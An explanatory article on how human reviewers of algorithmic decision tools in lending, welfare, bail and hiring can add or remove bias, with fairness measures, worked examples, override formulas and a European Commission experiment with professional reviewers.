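# Bias added by human oversight of algorithmic decisions, and the records, audits and appeals needed beside it

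## What human review of algorithmic decisions is and how bias in it is measured

Banks, welfare offices, employers and police forces use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, whose benefit claim needs a closer look or which applicants get an interview. These algorithms are decision tools, which score, rank or recommend an outcome for a person's case. A tool may be a statistical model that has learned from past cases or a short list of fixed rules. In human review, a person (the reviewer) checks individual cases before or after the tool's output takes effect. Human oversight is a wider term. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines it to cover monitoring a system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The paper comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Oversight includes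 case review, training, record-keeping and the power to switch the tool off.

Laws and official assessments often name human review as the safeguard against discrimination by algorithms. But reviewers bring their own beliefs and habits to their decisions, so review can remove a tool's bias, leave it in place or add more.

### One application from score to appeal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of €10,000. She enters her income, debts and employment on the bank's website. The bank's scoring tool combines these with her payment record into a score of 580. The bank's cut-off is 600, so the tool recommends refusal. A loan officer then reviews the score, the recommendation and the documents. The officer may notice that her income fell last year because of parental leave, and approve the loan. This would be an override, which is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation.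 Or the officer may look at the file for a minute and confirm the refusal. The bank informs her of the decision by letter. If she objects and the bank has an appeal procedure, a second person reopens the file and can change the outcome.

A bank can separately record the score, the recommendation, the officer's decision and the result of any appeal. A difference between men and women can appear or disappear between any two of these stages. The applicant sees almost none of this. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that a customer refused by a bank's system cannot see why, or whether the system refuses a disproportionate share of women. An officer reviewing a single file cannot see whether there is such a disproportion either.

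In the loan example, nothing takes effect until the officer agrees. Many organisations involve people less. A welfare office may let the tool settle routine claims and send a person only the exceptions, such as a claim where income records conflict with the income the claimant declared (the EDPS uses this case to show when a person should take over from the tool). Elsewhere, a supervisor reviews approval rates by group, numbers of overrides and a sample of past decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes this kind of review, with 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. It also provides for operators who can halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault.

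People use "human in the loop" for nearly all of these arrangements. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) find a typical definition of the phrase so vague that it is "practically meaningless". "Human on the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but need not. It is more informative to ask, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues do, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits until someone tells it to act.

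How the review is arranged limits how much bias a reviewer can remove or add. An officer who must approve each loan can influence every outcome. A caseworker who handles exceptions can influence only the claims referred for review, and the referral rule may disproportionately affect one group, such as people with several part-time jobs and untidy income records. A supervisor who monitors totals will miss individual mistakes but can notice refusals accumulating in one group.

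A formal right to decide also doesn't show how much a person contributes to a decision. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove they followed it blindly, because officers who checked carefully and found the tool right would also have followed it.

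### Three reasons for requiring a person

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reviews the literature on human oversight and fairness and finds three reasons to involve a person.

One reason for human review is that people can catch errors and bias. Corrêa and colleagues take the case of border police who use software to pick out possible criminals from airline passenger records. The software yields only probabilities, so officers check its results before they investigate anyone. The practical objections are that officers may rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. Corrêa and colleagues still judge the extra check preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. These objections all concern reviewers who fail to remove the tool's bias and don't cover reviewers who add bias of their own.

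People can also be held responsible for decisions, as when a doctor confirms a computer's diagnosis. A court cannot make software compensate a victim, and the threat of liability does not deter it. Making a person responsible works only if that person has real authority. When Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites the group as an example of symbolic oversight.

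The last reason is attention to individual circumstances, which Corrêa and colleagues call empathy. In their example, a teacher asks why a student keeps failing, learns that the student has an undiagnosed disability or cares for siblings at home, and extends a deadline, whereas a fixed standard would have penalised the student.

This last reason conflicts with the first, because a reviewer who can consider circumstances can also consider them unevenly. If a loan officer asks some applicants about a bad year but refuses others without asking, the pattern may be unfair even if each act of leniency is defensible. Corrêa and colleagues report two relevant ideas of fairness from the technical literature. Individual fairness requires similar results for people with the same attributes, while group fairness requires proportionally similar outcomes across groups. Reviewers judge individuals, so measuring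 group fairness requires looking at their decisions together.

### Disparity, bias and discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, whatever its cause. Bias is a systematic disadvantage to a group that relevant differences between cases do not justify. If a bank approves 65% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, there is a disparity, but whether there is bias depends on who applied and what the bank may properly take into account. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) treats statistical disparities as a possible reason to consider whether discrimination has occurred. Equal approval rates can also hide bias if one group's applicants were better qualified.

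Discrimination is a legal concept, which European law divides into direct and indirect forms. Direct discrimination means treating people in comparable situations differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. For example, a loan officer might demand extra payslips only from applicants with foreign-sounding names. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that, under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It does not have to be intentional. A bank that tells its officers to refuse anyone with under three years at their present address disadvantages recent immigrants, and would have to show that the rule predicts repayment and that no milder rule would do. Americans call indirect discrimination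 "disparate impact".

The law gives no number for "particular disadvantage". *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) reports that the European Court of Justice has set no clear threshold and uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more".

### Three measures

To tell whether human review changed anything, an assessor needs measures that apply to both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions. Three such measures are common in this field.

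| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | One group's rate of an outcome divided by another group's; 1 means equal rates | A bank approves 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men: 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6 |
| Difference in false-positive rates | Among people who did nothing wrong, the share flagged in one group minus the share flagged in the other | An office flags 20 of 200 honest claimants in group A and 8 of 200 in group B: 10% − 4% = 6 percentage points |
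| Conditional demographic parity | Compare selection rates only among comparably qualified people; parity means the rates are equal | Among applicants with good credit, a bank approves 60 of 80 in group A and 30 of 40 in group B: 75% in both |

The selection-rate ratio needs the least data, only outcomes and group membership. It does not account for qualifications, and it depends on which outcome is counted. If a bank approves 96% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94, which looks harmless. But the refusal rates are 4% and 10%, so the bank refuses women two and a half times as often.

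False-positive rates measure mistakes, which are often what matters to the people affected, but calculating them requires knowing which decisions were wrong. An office that investigates only the claimants it flags never learns how many others it should have flagged, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Analysts also have to define "positive". In fraud control it usually means a flag, which is bad for the claimant. In lending, some analysts use it for an approval and others for a predicted default.

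The third measure addresses the objection that raw rates compare unlike people. In the table's example, the other 20 applicants in group A and the other 60 in group B have weak credit, and the bank approves a quarter of each, 5 and 15 people respectively. Overall, it approves 65 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, a ratio of 0.69, although it approves both groups at the same rate within each credit band.

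Whether that clears the bank depends on which applicants count as "comparable". If past discrimination lowered group B's credit records, comparing applicants within credit bands hides its effect. This danger is greater when a reviewer supplied the information used to match applicants. If an assessor compares only applicants whom officers rated "reliable in interview", the result will not show any bias in those ratings. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* warns that imposing parity could also hurt the protected group where a true difference exists, such as one linked to age in financial services. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) gives fairness metrics "a certain role" in preventing discrimination, and holds that the contextual judgement of courts is hard to automate.

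### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the selection-rate ratio comes from American employment practice. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The bank's ratio of 0.6 would be well below this threshold if the rule applied to bank customers.

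The guidelines allow exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A smaller difference may count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. With 10,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, though chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap. With five applicants in each group, three approvals in one and two in the other give a ratio of 0.67, which fails, but one more approval in the second group would raise the ratio to 1.

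Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the figure to Californian guidance of 1972. By one participant's account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%, and it gave enforcement staff who could not run statistical tests something to use. Official answers published with the federal guidelines describe it as a rule of thumb "not intended as a legal definition". American courts give more weight to significance tests, and in one recent case a federal court held that meeting the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defence. Even a clear statistical gap does not settle a case, because the employer can still argue business necessity. The main US fair-lending regulations do not mention the rule in connection with disparate impact, and Watkins and Chen criticise software toolkits that apply it to any dataset as though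 it were the law.

The 0.8 threshold is also losing standing in the United States. The guidelines never had the force of legislation, because under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In autumn 2026 the commission's plan to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. The Federal Trade Commission had already given up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. An assessor can still use 0.8 as a prompt to look closer, but not as proof that a process is lawful, especially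 in Europe.

### When the tool passes and the decisions fail

Developers usually calculate these measures on the tool's output. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that unless the decision-maker strictly follows the tool, the actual decisions may not meet a fairness requirement that its output meets.

Suppose a tool recommends loans for 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's to men's approval rates is 1. Officers then approve 10 men the tool would have refused and refuse 10 women it would have approved, which leaves 60 men and 40 women approved and lowers the ratio to 0.67. The officers agreed with the tool in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. A manager who watched only that rate might worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, but the disparity came entirely from the 20 overrides. Selective adherence,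 in which reviewers follow the tool when it fits their stereotypes and depart from it when it does not, would produce this pattern.

Reviewers can also undo the common precaution of leaving sex or ethnicity out of a tool to make it fairer. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, modelled a decision-maker who starts with an exaggerated belief about the difference between two groups and updates it on seeing the tool's prediction. In an example of their simplest case with invented numbers, a loan officer believes that women with a given file repay 10 percentage points less often than men with the same file, when the true gap is 2 points. A tool that ignores sex gives one repayment rate for that file, so the officer adjusts both estimates by the same amount and the gap stays at 10. Separate rates for men and women, estimated from enough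 data, would move the gap towards 2.

Their laboratory experiment was consistent with this. Participants estimated test-takers' mathematics scores using an average score for similar people. When that average pooled men and women, participants rated women below men on average, although the women had scored higher. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. The results are preliminary. Gillis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to participants misunderstanding how the relationship between education and scores differs for men and women, not to lower ratings of women with otherwise similar profiles. They acknowledge there may be other reasons to keep characteristics such as sex out of a tool.

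Review can also reduce bias, and a tool that fails a fairness test may still improve on what came before it. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* cites a simulation suggesting that judges with risk scores would produce smaller racial disparities than judges deciding alone. An assessor therefore needs the rates for what people decided before the tool arrived, what the tool recommends, and what people decide with it.

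Final totals alone can miss disparities, because those at different stages can cancel out. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the partly automated recruitment system at Barcelona's public employment agency, found overall parity alongside substantial disparities between stages, groups and sectors. In the loan example, the disparities did not cancel out. The tool passed a fairness test that the decisions made with it failed, and no test of the tool alone could have detected that failure.

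## Finding where reviewers can add bias

In the loan example above, ten extra approvals for men and ten extra refusals for women made the final decisions unbalanced, even though the tool was balanced. Overrides are the most visible way reviewers can add bias, but people's choices also affect the result before an officer opens a file and after the officer closes it. An assessor can check which cases reach a reviewer, what the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer accepts the advice, which way the overrides go, what the employer asks for and rewards, and whether the decisions later become training data.

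Few rules require anyone to look this widely. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. The legal scholar Talia Gillis observes in *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, that most oversight requirements cover only the tool's predictions, even where the same rules require a person to decide. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases, but its bias tests cover the automated system.

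### Which cases reach a reviewer

Suppose a bank's tool refuses 600 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Officers review 300 of the refusals in group A but only 120 in group B, perhaps because people in group A phone the branch more often. They reverse 20% of the refusals they review in each group, which adds 60 approvals in group A and 24 in group B. Group A ends with 460 approvals and group B with 424, a selection-rate ratio of 0.92, although the tool approved both groups at the same rate and the officers reversed the same share of the refusals they reviewed in each.

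An assessor who compared only the reviewed files would find 20% in both groups and miss the disparity, so the comparison has to start from every case the tool scored. Who picked the files also matters. If a written rule sends cases to review, the disparity comes from the rule (how to choose cases is a matter for the rules on overrides). If officers pick files that look odd to them, their expectations affect the outcome before they record any decision.

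In fraud control, review burdens claimants rather than giving them a second chance. A claimant whose file goes to an investigator may wait weeks for payment and have to produce documents, even if the investigator finds nothing. Data on final outcomes don't show this harm, so the office needs to record both the review and the decision.

### What the reviewer sees

A credit score predicts how likely an applicant is to repay, while a recommendation to approve or refuse also reflects how much risk the bank wants to take. An applicant who scores 580 would be recommended for approval at a bank with a cut-off of 560, but for refusal at a bank with a cut-off above 580. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measures what happens when judges who already have a prediction also get a recommendation.

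In Kentucky, judges decide whether a defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, that the state's risk score in 2011 came from twelve questions. For instance, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. Judges learned only whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the legislature began to recommend no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same, but the share of decisions without money bail for these defendants, which had been 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants.

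The new law also required judges to look at the risk levels, so some of that rise may come from judges who had not done so before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

In other settings the display has little effect. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were similarly accurate but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average. The university attached no recommendation or cut-off to the scores, and its officers also read essays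 and letters, whereas Kentucky judges set bail in minutes. Every admissions officer saw a score, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one at all changed their decisions.

An assessor needs the screens that reviewers used, with the dates of any changes, since a new label or colour code can alter outcomes even when the model stays the same. Reviewers also see information that the tool does not use. A bank can remove sex from its model, for example, but reviewers can still infer it from the applicant's first name in the file.

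### When the tool leaves out sex or ethnicity

In the earlier loan example, an officer's exaggerated belief survived because the tool's prediction contained nothing about the difference between men and women. Gillis and colleagues prove a more general result. Take applicants whose files are identical except for their group. Let Δ be the true average difference between the groups in the outcome that the officer wants to predict, and let δ be the difference the officer believes in before seeing any prediction. The officer then sees either one pooled average for everyone with that file or a separate average for each group, and revises the estimate for each applicant. If 0 ≤ Δ < δ, and the averages rest on enough past cases from both groups, then with near certainty:

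gap with separate averages < δ ≤ gap with a pooled average

If the bank applied the averages automatically, the order would be reversed, with the pooled average giving a gap of zero and the separate averages a gap of about Δ. Removing sex from the tool therefore narrows the disparity when the tool decides alone, but can widen it when a biased officer decides. With enough data, the separate averages also make the officer's estimates more accurate, provided there is a real difference between the sexes.

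In the simplest version of the model, the gap that remains with separate averages is a weighted average of belief and truth:

expected gap = (δ + kΔ) ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is larger when the bank has more past cases, when individual outcomes vary less and when the officer is less sure of the original belief. In the earlier loan example, the believed gap was 10 percentage points and the true gap was 2. With a k of 3, the believed gap falls to 4 points. If the officer is completely certain, k is 0 and the believed gap stays at 10 however much data the bank collects.

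An assessor should check that the model's assumptions hold before advising a bank to put sex back into its tool. The officer must overestimate the gap. If the officer believes there is no gap but the true gap is 2 points, separate averages will create a disparity (1.5 points when k is 3). The officer must also want accurate estimates, be able to read the averages, and be willing to learn from them. The model does not cover biased preferences, such as when an officer simply prefers lending to men.

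The result also requires training data without bias. If earlier staff wrongly recorded women as defaulters, separate averages for women and men would pass that error on to the officer as fact, and leaving sex out might make the predictions more accurate. Finally, the proof covers numerical estimates. Gillis and colleagues expect the main lesson to hold for yes-or-no decisions with a cut-off, but they leave the full analysis for later work.

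Their experiment with mathematics scores, in which 1,241 participants made 14,248 guesses, only partly supports the model. The earlier finding that separate averages closed the gap in ratings comes from profiles weighted to match the real population of test-takers. But the theorem is about people with the same file, and the closest comparison is between men and women with the same mix of ages and education. In that comparison, participants with a pooled average already rated the sexes about equally. Separate averages raised women's ratings, which brought them closer to women's true performance but widened the difference between the sexes. In a 2025 abstract, Gillis and colleagues state the general claim cautiously, writing that leaving out group information "may not reduce disparities and may even increase them in certain contexts".

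### Accepting or rejecting the advice

Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence can all distort a reviewer's response to a recommendation, but they affect the groups differently.

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that an automated system doesn't flag and to act on its incorrect advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A loan officer might miss a forged payslip because the tool didn't flag it, or confirm a refusal based on a debt even though the file shows the applicant has since repaid it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research that links overreliance to complex tasks and time pressure. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that officials may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

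Automation bias passes on whatever bias the tool has. It can also create a new disparity if one group's files are harder to check. If recent immigrants submit foreign tax documents that officers cannot read, officers will catch fewer of the tool's mistakes about them than about other people.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on it. Early experiments reviewed by Lee and colleagues found that people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. An officer who stops using the tool goes back to their own judgement, including any bias in it. But frequent disagreement with a tool does not prove aversion. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, staff on a child-welfare hotline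 were less likely to follow a displayed score when it misestimated the risk, even though departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

In selective adherence, reviewers follow or reject a tool's recommendation depending on what it is and whom it concerns. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges from four large American criminal courts described citing risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, while under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny.

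Favouring advice that fits one's own judgement becomes bias against a group when that judgement rests on a stereotype. For example, an officer who thinks immigrants are unreliable may confirm the tool's refusals of immigrants at a glance, but search the files of those it approved for a reason to refuse. A European Commission experiment on hiring and lending, described in the next section, examined how reviewers' own biases affect such choices.

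Each mechanism tends to produce a different pattern in the records, though none of the patterns is conclusive.

| Mechanism | What an assessor would find | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Few overrides, even where the file contains evidence against the recommendation; very short review times | The tool is usually right and the contrary evidence is weak |
| Algorithm aversion | Many overrides in all groups, with worse results than the tool's advice would have given | Reviewers pursue a goal that the outcome data do not measure |
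| Selective adherence | Reversal rates that differ by group and by direction among comparable cases | The files contain relevant facts that the tool did not use |

Written reasons can help show whether officers follow the score selectively. If they cite it whenever they refuse an immigrant but ignore it whenever they approve a citizen with the same score, selective adherence is the more likely explanation.

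### The direction of the overrides

To see what overrides do to a disparity, an assessor needs three numbers for each group. Let r be the tool's approval rate, d the share of its approvals that reviewers reverse, and u the share of its rejections that reviewers reverse. Then:

final approval rate = r(1 − d) + (1 − r)u

Here r(1 − d) is the share of applicants whose approval stands after review, and (1 − r)u is the share whom reviewers approve against the tool's advice. The formula covers all cases, so rejections that nobody reviews count as not reversed.

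Suppose a tool approves 40% of each group, and officers then reverse decisions at different rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool approves | 400 | 400 |
| Approvals reversed | 20 (d = 5%) | 40 (d = 10%) |
| Rejections reversed | 120 (u = 20%) | 60 (u = 10%) |
| Final approvals | 500 (50%) | 420 (42%) |

The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's falls from 1 to 0.84. Officers overrode 240 of 2,000 decisions, but that overall rate of 12% does not reveal the problem. The override rates by group, 14% in group A and 10% in group B, are misleading. A manager might conclude from them that officers interfere more with group A, but only a split by both group and direction shows that most overrides in group A favoured the applicant.

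Overrides can also narrow a disparity. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and the tool approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B. Officers reverse none of the approvals, 5% of group A's rejections and 15% of group B's. That adds 30 approvals for group A and 105 for group B, so the final rates are 43% and 40.5%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. A study that Lee and colleagues cite found a similar effect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Under the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward was 20%, and child-welfare staff narrowed it to 9%.

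Reviewers can shrink the gap between groups without correcting the tool's mistakes. If they use the same d and u for both groups, the difference in final rates equals the tool's difference multiplied by (1 − d − u). Officers who reversed 5% of approvals and 10% of rejections at random would make errors in both groups, yet they would shrink a 10-point gap to 8.5 points and raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.81. To tell correction from noise, an assessor has to look at which cases changed and, where possible, how they turned out.

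A wider gap does not prove that any individual officer treated the groups differently. Suppose the tool rejects 60% of both groups at two branches. The northern branch handles 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and reverses 20% of rejections. The southern branch handles 200 from group A and 800 from group B, and reverses 5%. Each branch treats the groups alike, but across the bank officers reverse 17% of group A's rejections and only 8% of group B's. This is still bias as defined here, since the branch that handles an application has nothing to do with the applicant's ability to repay. The remedy is to align the branches' reversal rates, because training officers about stereotypes would not address the cause.

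An earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024), found that the lenient recommendations benefited Black defendants less than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges who served populations with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations. The abstract and introduction of the 2025 version no longer report this result, so it deserves less weight than the main finding.

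Differences between cases are another possible explanation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges systematically departed from sentencing recommendations in ways that suggested they had other objectives. For example, they were lenient with young offenders despite high risk scores. A judge may well see youth as a reason for mercy even though it raises the predicted risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists age, marital status, employment and race as predictors of these departures. Mercy towards the young would not easily explain why race is a predictor. The review notes that Black offenders received longer sentences, which may point to bias among the judges.

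### The employer's instructions and incentives

Reviewers respond to what their employer asks for and to what might get them into trouble. McKay points out that a mistaken refusal to lend stays hidden, while everyone can see when an approved customer defaults. Bail decisions have the same imbalance. Loan officers therefore have a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, and this pressure will affect one group more if they have more doubts about it or expect more blame for mistakes involving it.

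A recommendation can shift blame away from the person who follows it. In Albright's interpretation of the Kentucky results, judges could share responsibility with the legislature if someone they released then committed a crime, because the legislature had recommended leniency. The 2024 version suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt less protected by the recommendation, which would explain why they followed it less. The data are consistent with that interpretation but do not test the judges' motives directly.

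Accountability can reduce bias or add it, depending on what reviewers are held accountable for. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. It suggests that direct contact with the people affected might have a similar effect. But if managers hold loan officers accountable only for defaults, the officers will look thoroughly for reasons to refuse loans.

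Office rules can have the same one-sided effect. Suppose a bank requires a manager's signature to approve a loan against the tool's advice, but not to refuse one. Busy officers will then reverse fewer rejections and just as many approvals. In the case where the tool approves 40% of one group and 30% of the other, officers who reverse 10% of rejections in both groups, and no approvals, raise the ratio of approval rates from 0.75 to 0.80. If the signature rule stops those reversals, the ratio falls back to 0.75, even though the officers treat both groups alike and the rule mentions neither.

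Some instructions lead reviewers more directly to favour a group. A bank might tell officers to "find a way" for customers of ten years' standing, few of whom will be recent immigrants. An officer who follows that instruction will add a disparity for which the bank is responsible. An assessor should therefore read targets, bonus schemes, training slides and sign-off rules along with the override log, and check whether a change in any of them coincided with a change in d or u.

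### Reviewed decisions as training data

Many organisations retrain their tools on past cases, so the reviewers' decisions become part of the tool. People's choices can also enter a tool through its original training data, before there is any output to review. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, built between 2014 and 2017, learned from ten years of the company's own hiring. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) recounts that the tool learned to penalise women. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the data accurately recorded an unjust world.

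Bias added by reviewers can grow each time a tool is retrained on their decisions. In the earlier example, the tool approved 40% of both groups, and officers moved the rates to 50% for group A and 42% for group B. Suppose the bank retrains the tool to predict officers' decisions, and the new version reproduces those rates. It could do so without data on group membership if other inputs, such as postcodes, differ enough between the groups. If officers then reverse its decisions at the same rates as before, the final approval rates become 57.5% and 43.6%, a ratio of 0.76. After another round the ratio is 0.71. In the long run each group's approval rate settles at u ÷ (u + d), where u is the share of the tool's rejections that officers reverse and d is the share of its approvals that they reverse. That is 80% for group A and 50% for group B, a ratio of 0.625.

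A real bank would probably tighten its cut-off as approvals rose, and officers might change their habits, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. But it shows how testing late can mislead a developer. After a single retraining, the tool itself has a ratio of 0.84, and a test will find a disparity in the model that began with the officers. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy paper from Queen's University in Canada, makes the general point that a disparity which widens after an organisation adopts a tool does not by itself identify the source of the unfairness.

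Training a model on repayment instead of officers' decisions avoids copying their judgements, but the officers still affect whose repayment the model learns from. The bank sees repayment only from people it approved, so creditworthy applicants whom officers wrongly refuse are missing from the training data. If this happens more often in group B, the next model will have fewer good payers from group B to learn from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related loop in speech recognition. Non-native speakers stop using a product that works badly for them, the developer then collects data only from native speakers, and the next version may be even more skewed towards native speakers.

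In fraud control and policing, investigators find offences only where they look. If police send more patrols to a neighbourhood because of a prediction, they make more arrests there, and the arrests appear to confirm the prediction. A welfare office that investigates one group more often will record more fraud in that group even if the true rates are equal.

The feedback loop can also distort tests of the tool. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that in product and film recommenders, adding users' feedback to the training data amplifies one kind of bias, while adding it to the test data reinforces another. If a bank measured its lending tool's accuracy by how often it agreed with loan officers, the tool would score lower each time it did not copy an officer's biased refusal.

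To trace these effects, a bank has to record the tool's original recommendation separately from the final decision, along with the version of the tool that produced it. If staff overwrite the recommendation when they override it, nobody can later calculate d or u, or tell which training examples reviewers changed. Losing the original recommendation also affects the choice of whether to include sex in the tool. Gillis and colleagues warn that data produced partly by biased decision-makers can sustain discrimination. Separate averages for men and women might otherwise correct an officer's exaggerated belief, but with such data they would appear to confirm it.

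## What experiments show about reviewers and biased recommendations

Experiments can distinguish blind acceptance of a recommendation from agreement with it. Researchers randomly assign people to see a biased recommendation, a fairer one or none, and then compare their choices. An override log is not enough to tell them apart because it does not show what a reviewer would have decided without the tool.

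Experiments on hiring and lending have produced very different results. European professionals barely followed their tools, while American volunteers copied a racially biased tool almost exactly. In an older experiment, one model narrowed a gender gap and another widened it. Differences in how the experiments were designed help explain when reviewers pass on a tool's bias and when they rely on their own judgment.

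### How the European Commission tested reviewers

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran its experiment in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented the main results in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and gave a full account in a report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

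The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, a task that stood in for doing a job. Each also decided how much of a loan to repay. A borrower would receive 100 points, turn them into 300 and return any amount to the lender. On average, applicants completed 61 sums and chose to repay 108 points.

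The researchers then used these results to train tools that predicted who would perform or repay well. The "generic" tool used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "fair" tool left out gender and nationality, so "fair" means only that it did not use them directly. The team had first tried a more elaborate bias correction, but it did not protect both characteristics satisfactorily at once. The generic tool strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

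Finally, 1,411 professionals, half from human resources and half from banking, acted as reviewers. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Reviewers were randomly assigned to work without a tool (460 people), with the fair tool (474) or with the generic tool (477). Those with a tool saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, on a five-step scale from "− −" to "+ +". Reviewers earned more if the person they chose completed more sums or repaid more.

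The researchers told reviewers that relying on the generic tool might lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair tool would prevent discrimination based on protected characteristics.

### What the professionals chose

Gaudeul and colleagues predicted before the experiment that reviewers would resist the generic tool more than the fair one, but the two tools influenced reviewers equally. This suggests that reviewers do not reliably catch a tool's bias, although Corrêa and colleagues give catching bias as one of the reasons for human review.

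Neither tool influenced reviewers much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 50%, and always following the tool would have given 100%. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's public summary from the EU Policy Lab, reports that reviewers were just as likely to follow either kind of tool, but leaves out how weak the influence was. Someone who read only the summary could think that reviewers usually deferred to the tools, when they mostly decided for themselves.

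| | No tool | Fair tool | Generic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in reviewers' choices | Against men | None detected | Against women |
| Average repayment by chosen borrowers, in points | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Average repayment if reviewers had followed the tool | – | 115 | 120 |
| Average sums completed by chosen workers | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Average sums if reviewers had followed the tool | – | 61 | 65 |

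The bias that disappeared with the fair tool was against men. Reviewers without a tool chose the woman in about 54% of pairs that differed in gender but were otherwise similar, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.85 for men relative to women. Because this bias was small, a tool that shifted choices by only a few percentage points could cancel or reverse it.

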